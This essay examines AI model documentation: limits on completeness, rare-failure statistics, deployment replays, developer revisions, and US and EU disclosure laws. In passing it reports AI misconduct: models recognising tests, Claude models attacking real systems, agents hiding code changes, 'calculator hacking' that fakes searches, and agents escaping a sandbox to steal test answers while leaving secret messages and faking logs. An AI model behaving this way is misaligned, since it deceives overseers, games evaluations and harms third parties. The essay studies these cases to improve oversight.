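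If a model recognises that it is being tested, the failure rates in its system card may be too low, and the same tests can't measure by how much. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model would behave worse outside one.

A model can also mistake a real situation for an exercise and do things that would be harmless only in an exercise. This seemed a natural explanation for the cybersecurity incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic checked it by editing a transcript to make the situation look more obviously real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that it was more likely to do real harm but attacked anyway, so mistaking reality for a test can't be the whole explanation.

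Developers can make their tests more like real use. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour by simulating deployment with records of how its own staff use Codex, its coding tool. Such a test should be harder for a model to recognise than an invented scenario, because it consists of real work. But a developer can't fully check the forecast until customers are using the model. Behaviour that a model shows only when it doesn't recognise a test is therefore the clearest example of a limitation found in use, since more testing of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

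The developer can still disclose that its models may recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic does so in a set of case studies in which agents altered records or hid changes to code. It reports signs that the model recognised the test in some runs, and says it can't rule out subtler forms of recognition.

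## Can documentation be complete on the day of release?

If some failures appear only in use, a developer could say that no model card can list them all, and that nobody should blame it for a short one. The argument that a card can't be complete has three premises:

1. What a model does depends on what people give it and on the software around it.
2. People use a model in far more ways than anyone can test.
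3. Some of those ways don't exist yet when the developer releases the model.

No document written on the day of release can therefore list every failure, but this only partly excuses a model card that says little about limitations.

In August 2025, a routing fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, and more after a routine change in how the company spread traffic between machines. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The model hadn't changed since its release, but many users got worse answers, and Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model card written at launch could not have described this fault, which didn't exist yet.

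### What a clean test result rules out

To quantify the second premise, suppose a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent tests all find no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so this rate is roughly 3/*n*.

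| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. A run of 10,000 tests without a failure is good evidence that the failure isn't common. But a developer needs about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once.

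A complete model card would have to include every failure mode, which is harder than finding any one of them. Suppose a model has 100 unrelated failure modes that each occur once in a million conversations. After 3 million tests, each has a 5% chance of not having appeared, so about five will be missing from the card. The chance that the card lists all 100 is 0.6%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 7.6 million tests.

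The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will do and that the graders notice every failure. If ordinary use triggers a failure ten times as often as the tests do, 10,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% in ordinary use, instead of 0.03%. Ten thousand tests made by rewording 100 prompts may be little more informative than 100 tests. If the graders miss half of all failures, every ceiling in the table doubles.

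Testers can also do much better than random sampling when they know where to look, as the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs of its hacking exercise showed. The huge numbers in the table therefore apply only to failures nobody suspects, and a developer can't use them to justify not looking for a failure it suspected.

### Forecasting failures beyond the test set

A developer can also get more information out of each test. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. If testers repeat a request 1,000 times, the model may refuse 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a request produces the behaviour being tested its elicitation probability. For some behaviours, Jones and colleagues could calculate this probability directly from the model, without repeated sampling.

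Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests most likely to elicit the harmful behaviour. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant proportion each time *n* grows tenfold, so testers can measure the trend on a small set of requests and extend it to larger sets.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The values of −ln *Q* are 9.2 and 6.9, a fall of a quarter. Taking off another quarter for each further tenfold step gives 0.56% for one request in 10,000, 2.1% for one in 100,000 and 5.4% for one in a million. A developer that tested 1,000 requests and saw almost no failures should then expect the worst of a million requests to succeed about once in 18 attempts. (The actual method fits a line through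 the ten highest probabilities rather than through two points.)

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%. They underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, so they more often erred on the side of caution. They also forecast whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Where no instruction in the test set had yet made the model prefer the bad answer, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average.

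Even with a tenfold margin of error, a developer that expects a failure rate between 0.1% and 10% knows enough to warn its customers. A bigger worry is how far the forecasts have to extend. Jones and colleagues checked them up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but going from 1,000 tests to 100 million conversations is a jump of five. They also assumed that users' requests resemble the test requests, and did not study what happens when they don't. The method helps estimate the rate of a known failure but can't reveal an unknown one, because testers have to name a behaviour before they can measure how likely it is.

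*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) surveys several other approaches researchers have tried since. Some vary the inputs, some focus on the randomness in a model's answers, and some use the model's internal activations to guide the search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of individual probabilities, which could improve forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. Progress on producing examples of a rare behaviour on demand seems slower. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method beat simply sampling until the behaviour appears and then training a model on those examples, and finding the first examples this way is still slow.

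### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has worked on making pre-release tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

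The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. But the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcome for only one release, GPT-5.4, and there assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

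Replays also reduce the problem of models recognising tests. An AI detector labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, but it also gave that label to about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

There may be few enough common failure modes to write down, and customers don't also need a list of every sentence that triggers them. Across these releases, calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT, which suggests that the list of failures isn't endless.

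This applies only to fairly common failures in ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4, the researchers expected to detect new behaviours only if they occurred at a rate above about 0.003%. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. The researchers excluded business accounts, Codex, conversations with attachments and all software that connects to the models through OpenAI's programming interface. Customers' own tools and instructions probably vary most in these excluded uses.

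Williams and colleagues believe a replay would have revealed calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model that did it. As such methods spread, developers will less often be able to say that a failure could be found only in use. Developers without logs of their own can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In OpenAI's trial, forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

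A replay cannot include conversations that nobody has had yet, so the third premise is the strongest of the three. New connectors, world events and applications change what people ask, and people use a more capable model for things they never tried with the old one. But this excuses a gap in the card only until the new use appears, because the developer can then test it and add the result.

### Why incomplete does not mean thin

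Suppose a model has 50 failure modes that matter to customers. The developer knows about 20, could find another 15 with cheap tests, and has no reasonable way to find the remaining 15 before release. Its model card lists two. Of the other 48, only 15 are missing because complete testing is impossible. The developer withheld 18 and didn't test for 15.

The argument that documentation can't be complete on the day of release doesn't justify withholding the 18 known limitations, because a developer can write down what it knows even if it doesn't know everything. It doesn't justify missing the 15 untested ones either, because a developer that can't run every test still needs another reason for skipping an easy one, such as cost or not having thought of it.

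It can be hard to tell which defence applies, as it was when Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that misalignment this severe was present. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it later built one, the failure was easy to see. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. It is debatable whether Anthropic should have thought of this test earlier, given the milder cases in its earlier system cards.

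A better objection to publishing partial lists is that they can mislead. A hospital that reads a detailed warning about medication doses in Thai may assume that the model works well in Vietnamese, when the developer never tested that language. A vague statement that the model makes mistakes wouldn't create that impression, but it wouldn't warn the hospital about Thai either. The developer could keep the detailed warning and prevent the false impression by also stating that it tested no other languages in the region.

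### A standard that developers can meet

A weaker standard than completeness would ask a developer to do four things:

1. Report every failure it knows about, including those it can't explain.
2. Say what it tested, how many times and under what conditions.
3. Say which likely uses it did not test.
4. Add to and correct the card as it learns more, and date the changes.

The developer of the shopping agent could meet the first three in a few lines. It would report that the agent ordered twice without permission in 200 simulated purchases and that nobody knows why. It would add that all the purchases were in English and that it had not tested several agents sharing an account.

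Readers need to know the number of tests because, under the 3/*n* rule, "We observed no failures" leaves open a failure rate of up to about 6% after 50 tests, but only about 0.006% after 50,000. A list of everything the developer didn't test would be endless, so it makes sense to include only untested uses that the developer advertises or that customers often ask about. Developers already disclose some limits of their testing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' capabilities.

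Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their predicted failure rates in the system card and report the actual rates after release, which would make revisions easier to check. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have had to add to GPT-5.4's card that calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted, a figure it published in the research paper.

Outsiders would still have trouble checking whether a developer had reported everything it knew. But none of the four requirements depends on knowledge a developer couldn't have.

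### How OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their documents

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote in the system card that it was working on better tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress. On 27 October, it published *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports on an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released that update on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

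OpenAI created two new sets of tests for this update, one on unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one on mental health. The August version gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of the tests on emotional reliance and 27.3% of those on mental health. The October version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI cautions that the error rates in these tests don't represent average traffic. It also reported that the score on extremist content fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.5%.

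OpenAI named a gap in its testing at launch, filled it fairly quickly and published a very bad score for its own model, but only 24 days after replacing the version that received the score. A therapist who read the card in August would have learned that better tests were coming, but not that the model failed nearly three quarters of the difficult conversations in one of them. For much of the time before publication, OpenAI may not have known this either, which would make it an untested limitation. But it presumably had the August version's score before it released the fix, since it needed a baseline for measuring the improvement. If so, it withheld the score for at least 24 days.

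OpenAI kept the tests after the update and made them part of its standard review before release, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For that model, it also reported early measurements from live use and explained why they differ from the test scores. The tests mostly use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already misbehaved. Customers need both the test scores, which reflect something close to a worst case, and the live figures, which give an idea of how common a problem is.

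Some documents that developers call updates describe a new model instead of revising what was written about an earlier one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, is the card for a new model, GPT-5.2, and refers readers to two earlier cards for most of its safeguards. Developers can keep publishing documents like this without correcting the older ones.

Anthropic has revised its published judgement of the risk from its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish Risk Reports, which assess how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as very low. In April, it called the risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". On 14 August, it raised the rating to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

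According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Neither rating comes with a number, so a reader can't tell how much the estimate moved. The rating also concerns catastrophes, so it is of little use to a firm deciding whether to let Claude answer its email.

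The same report contains a more useful correction, because anyone who relied on the February report can see which statement was wrong and why. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in its February report, where it rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now says the risk at that time was low. It searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse.

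A developer's first explanation of a failure may need revising too. On 30 July Anthropic described the hacking incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have based such strong claims on what Claude wrote. The August rating came before this less favourable account of the incidents behind it.

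Developers can also only add later findings to their documentation if they look for them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the August report but is sceptical of Anthropic's assurance that it would notice if its models misbehaved badly. Models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs, and Anthropic found the attacks on real systems only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. Anthropic also left some of what it knew out of the August report. A Claude model reviewed the draft for Anthropic using internal documents, and objected that one informative incident had been completely redacted when Anthropic could have outlined it. Anthropic published the review and called its criticisms fair.

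Readers also need to be able to find the revisions. Anthropic lists the dated versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on one page, and half of them come with a marked-up copy showing what changed. A model card could work the same way, so that a customer who opens the original card a year later sees the newer findings first.

### The comparison with drug labels

Medicines have had incomplete documentation for much longer than AI models. Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32% of them had a serious safety event after approval. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and 59 safety announcements. The median time to a drug's first event was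 4.2 years, according to Fricker, a reporter for the cancer news site ecancer.

One reason is sample size. According to the medical news site MDedge, most of the main trials behind a drug's approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a trial of 1,000 patients finds no cases of liver failure, the true rate could still be 0.3% by the 3/*n* rule, or 3,000 cases in a million patients. Haste may also matter, since Downing and colleagues found more safety events among drugs that had received accelerated approval and those approved close to a regulatory deadline.

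More recent figures look worse but count more kinds of event. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count.

These studies support the claim that documentation can't be complete at release, even after years of trials and a regulator's review, but they don't justify thin documentation. Drug makers still list the side effects they saw in trials, usually with rates, even though others may turn up later.

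AI models differ from drugs in several ways, and not all of the differences favour AI developers. Another 10,000 test conversations cost very little compared with another 10,000 patients, so small samples are a much weaker excuse for an AI company. Rare failures should also surface sooner. If users have 100 million conversations a day with a model, a one-in-a-million failure will occur about 100 times on the first day. A company that runs the model on its own servers may have the transcripts, whereas a drug company has to wait for doctors and patients to report problems.

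Other differences make an AI developer's job harder. A drug stays the same molecule for decades, but OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 after three months. A warning that took 4.2 years would describe a model that hardly anyone still used. People also give chatbots tasks that the developer never considered, usually with no equivalent of a doctor or pharmacist who has read the label. And a developer can often remove a failure by retraining the model, so it has less reason to describe the failure afterwards.

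The largest difference between a drug label and a model card is who controls the content. The FDA approves the wording of a drug label and can require the company to change it when new risks emerge. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to put in a model card and whether to revise it.

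## Whether legal duties and legal protection increase disclosure

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have started to require some documentation from AI developers. Other proposals would give legal protection to developers that report failures. The effects of these measures could also help test why developers stay silent. If they fear lawsuits, legal protection should increase disclosure. If they fear losing customers to a rival that discloses less, a duty on every developer should increase it, because no developer could then gain customers by staying silent. In the earlier example of two developers with 50 customers each, such a duty would bring each to 53 customers, which neither would reach by acting alone.

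The tests are hard to interpret because a duty can also fail when the penalty is too small. For example, a developer that spends $100,000 documenting a limitation and gains $60,000 in goodwill loses $40,000 by publishing. A $1 million fine would make publishing the better choice if the chance of being fined for silence were above 4%. If publishing would also bring $5 million in lawsuits, even a certain $1 million fine wouldn't be enough, but a $300 million fine would be enough at a chance of about 1.7%. Legal protection has a different weakness, since developers can't disclose results that nobody has.

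### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a few companies can afford. The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model, either separately or as part of a model card. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

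Known limitations aren't on that list. A developer whose model gives wrong medication doses in Thai would have to disclose that the model supports Thai, but wouldn't have to disclose the dosing errors.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition excludes harm from a chatbot that handles self-harm badly in thousands of separate conversations, however many people are hurt.

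Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the approach as "very light-touch" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

SB 53 does little to reduce developers' fear of lawsuits. A reasonable statement about catastrophic risk, made in good faith, can't count as misleading under SB 53, but a company that complies can still be liable under other laws. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from its report, but must keep the unredacted information for five years, which gives plaintiffs another record to request. The law exempts incident reports from California's public records act. The exemption stops journalists from getting the reports from the state, but wouldn't by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding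 the company's copy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The text on the New York State Senate's website, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same computing threshold, definition of catastrophic risk and list of contents for the transparency report as California's law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each. The act gives injured people no new right to sue.

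New York's financial regulator may also add reporting or publication requirements beyond those in the act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version of the act dropped a requirement for outside audits. Illinois's law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

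Congress may override all three. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also replace state AI laws. The Senate version would add a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, so a company could be freed from California's paperwork requirements but face much stricter federal ones.

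### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act does cover ordinary limitations, but mostly in documents that the public doesn't see. Under Article 53, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must give downstream developers enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The company must also keep a technical file, including its tests of the model and their results, and give it to regulators on request. It must keep both sets of documents up to date, which SB 53 doesn't require for transparency reports.

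This article therefore gives a firm that builds a shopping agent on somebody else's model a legal basis for asking how often the model places unauthorized orders, but it gives none to a person who uses the finished agent. Most freely released open-source models are exempt from both requirements, so the Act wouldn't make many hobbyists on Hugging Face fill in their empty risk sections.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developers must test for serious risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. One death can count as a serious incident, so the EU could require a report on a case like *Raine*, although California would not.

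The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that signs the transparency chapter promises to answer downstream developers' reasonable questions about limitations, normally within 14 days. The safety chapter requires companies to send the AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, but to publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce those risks.

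| Law | What developers must document | Are ordinary failures covered? | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Basic facts in public at release; large developers add summaries of catastrophic risk | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | No, unless the regulator adds them | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Information for downstream developers; a technical file for regulators | Yes, but not for the public | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
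| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk, since August 2025 | Risk assessments and serious incidents, reported to the AI Office | Only if they cause serious harm | The same |

The Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, and developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, as in the example above.

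### What has changed since the duties began

The model cards described in earlier sections allow a rough comparison of disclosure before and after SB 53 took effect. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both had cards on the day of release in November 2025, before the duty began. xAI dated its card for Grok 4.20 seven weeks after the public beta opened, even though the law was already in force. This doesn't establish a violation, because xAI may have published the required facts elsewhere, and it is debatable whether a beta counts as a release. But the law evidently didn't ensure that customers had a full system card on the first day.

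Google's "Known Limitations" section had the same sentence about hallucinations in September 2026 as in May 2025. This is unsurprising, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose limitations and the EU lets them give this information to customers privately.

A few cards are not enough to isolate the effect of a law, especially when the models, the companies and public attention all changed in the same months. A better study would follow the same companies over time and compare what they write about catastrophic risks, which the law covers, with what they write about ordinary failures. If only their reporting on catastrophic risks became fuller after January 2026, the legal duty would be a likely cause. California's first annual summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, but it will contain only anonymized totals.

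In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the sandbox for an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

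Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the OpenAI incident probably fell outside all three state laws. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm to someone, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The evaluator METR later reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their logs. A company therefore has to decide whether an incident is reportable before outsiders have the evidence to question its decision.

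OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, on 21 July. This is only modest evidence that companies will volunteer bad news, because Hugging Face had announced the breach five days earlier and would have kept looking for the culprit. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request fits the explanation from competition, since a company that expects to disclose would want its rivals to do the same. It would also make sense if OpenAI wanted good publicity, or rules that a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

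Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave companies room to experiment while lawmakers gather information for better rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), also treats generating evidence as the law's purpose, but adds that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case counts against the argument that the law works by staying narrow, because the law produced no evidence about one of the year's most informative incidents.

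### Box-ticking and the burden on small companies

A developer can meet a documentation duty while disclosing little. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the EU's Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on which methods qualify. A company can therefore choose a weak method and still produce a long report.

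SB 53 also penalises large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies, has warned that many are quietly retreating from their safety commitments, according to KQED. Fear of penalties could be one reason, but companies were under commercial pressure to do this anyway. Compliance is also difficult to check. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to do so and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

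A duty to publish test results can also discourage testing, as Polinsky and Shavell showed. Arnold and Llerena raise the same concern about reporting duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. Without minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, though they write the framework themselves.

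The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objects mainly to the cost for start-ups. In *AI Model Facts*, an article the firm published, Perault argues that penalties for inaccurate or incomplete disclosures can make compliance extremely expensive, because a company has to make sure it makes no errors. A large company has lawyers and policy staff for this work, while a start-up may not have a general counsel. If each state also required different disclosures, the rules could strengthen the biggest companies.

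This objection is weak against SB 53, which exempts nearly every start-up through its computing threshold and fines only companies with over $500 million in revenue. It would be much stronger against a law that required everyone on Hugging Face to document ordinary failures. Such a law could limit the burden by requiring small developers to report only results they already have. The developer of the shopping agent could report two unauthorized orders in 200 simulated purchases without hiring anyone.

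Perault also argues that many disclosure rules violate the First Amendment. American courts more readily accept rules that require companies to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, provided the burden isn't undue. A federal appeals court blocked two California requirements, one for companies to give opinions on risks to children and one for social media companies to report on their moderation policies. By this reasoning, a requirement to publish measured failure rates should be easier to defend than a requirement to predict future harms. SB 53 may therefore require the kind of disclosure that is harder to defend in court, although it lets companies use their own assessments.

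Perault instead proposes a short fact sheet for each base model, with its release date, languages, benchmark scores, knowledge cutoff, the company's location and links to its terms. Developers would have to correct it if they learned that something important had changed. This would cost little, and the knowledge cutoff is a real limitation. But a hospital wouldn't learn about the doses in Thai from the sheet, and many developers already publish most of what is on it.

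### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) relies on lawsuits instead of required reports. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or on the company's servers. European plaintiffs therefore won't have to argue that a chatbot is a product, as American plaintiffs may still have to. The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

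An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Courts presume a defect if the company disobeys such an order, and can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases.

The defence for undiscoverable defects roughly matches the distinction between untested limitations and limitations found in use. A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. The standard is objective and based on the most advanced knowledge available, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. If researchers had already published a test for sycophancy, for example, a developer that had never run it would struggle to claim that nobody could have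 found the fault.

The defence also narrows while a company keeps control of its product, for instance through updates. If a defect that was undiscoverable at release becomes discoverable six months later, a developer that still runs the model on its own servers would find it hard to use the defence. Member states may remove the defence altogether for some products.

If liability causes silence, the Directive could lead developers to disclose less in model cards, because it makes them easier to sue. But they also have less reason to stay silent under the Directive, because liability doesn't depend on what the developer knew, courts can order developers to hand over records, and European courts rarely award punitive damages. A warning helps the developer if it changes what users can reasonably expect, though it can't make an unsafe product safe. The Directive covers death, injury, medically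 recognised psychological harm, and damage to consumers' property and data. A firm whose AI agent places an unwanted order can't claim under it, so the Directive gives developers little reason to document that kind of failure. Its effects on model cards will take years to appear, because it doesn't apply to models already on the market.

### What happened when hospitals and pilots reported mistakes

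Hospitals and doctors face a similar choice between admitting an error and waiting to see if anyone sues. The University of Michigan's health system began a programme in 2001 to investigate errors, tell patients about them, apologise and offer compensation when its care had been at fault. It defended itself when it thought the care had been reasonable. Kachalia and colleagues compared the years before and after in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2010:

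| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs fell by about 59%. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may have caused only part of the drop. But admitting mistakes evidently didn't cause a large increase in lawsuits.

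Michigan's experience is evidence that candour can cost less than companies fear, but it doesn't show that legal protection increases disclosure, because Michigan didn't give its doctors immunity. The hospital also offered money to particular patients it had already identified. A developer could do something similar for the few organizations that its agents had attacked, but when it publishes a system card, it discloses a fault to millions of strangers at once without offering them anything.

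To protect admissions, most American states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. *Sorry Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that under these laws surgeons faced about as many claims as before, while other doctors became more likely to be sued, perhaps because an apology can alert a patient to an error they would have missed. A similar rule for model cards would stop plaintiffs from quoting a published failure rate to a jury, but they could still learn about the failure and look for other evidence, so developers that fear this would still not disclose it.

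Aviation has better evidence on protection. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe events from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removed their names. The aviation regulator, the FAA, can't use these reports to punish anyone unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way. The FAA had started its own programme a year earlier, but handed the reports to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

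NASA has received more than two million reports, and now gets roughly 100,000 a year, but those totals don't show how many people would have reported without protection. In Denmark, a change in the law in 2001 raised reports from air traffic controllers from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from an aviation safety network called GAIN. The new law promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment, but it also made reporting compulsory, so the increase shows how well a duty and protection can work together, but not which mattered more.

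Anonymous reporting by pilots is only loosely comparable to disclosure by AI developers, because a pilot risks losing a licence while a company risks lawsuits and lost sales. Anonymity addresses both of the company's worries, so even a successful anonymous scheme for AI wouldn't show whether fear of lawsuits or fear of lost sales had kept companies quiet. Anonymous reports also leave out which model has the fault, which buyers need to know.

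### Safe harbours and tiered disclosure for AI

Some recent proposals borrow from aviation. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, plus a voluntary, anonymous database at the standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's database for aviation. They also cite a medical project that pooled data from malpractice claims, and credit its findings with helping to cut deaths sharply. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize their reports to government, so that they don't suffer for uncovering problems. They also suggest keeping commercial secrets confidential.

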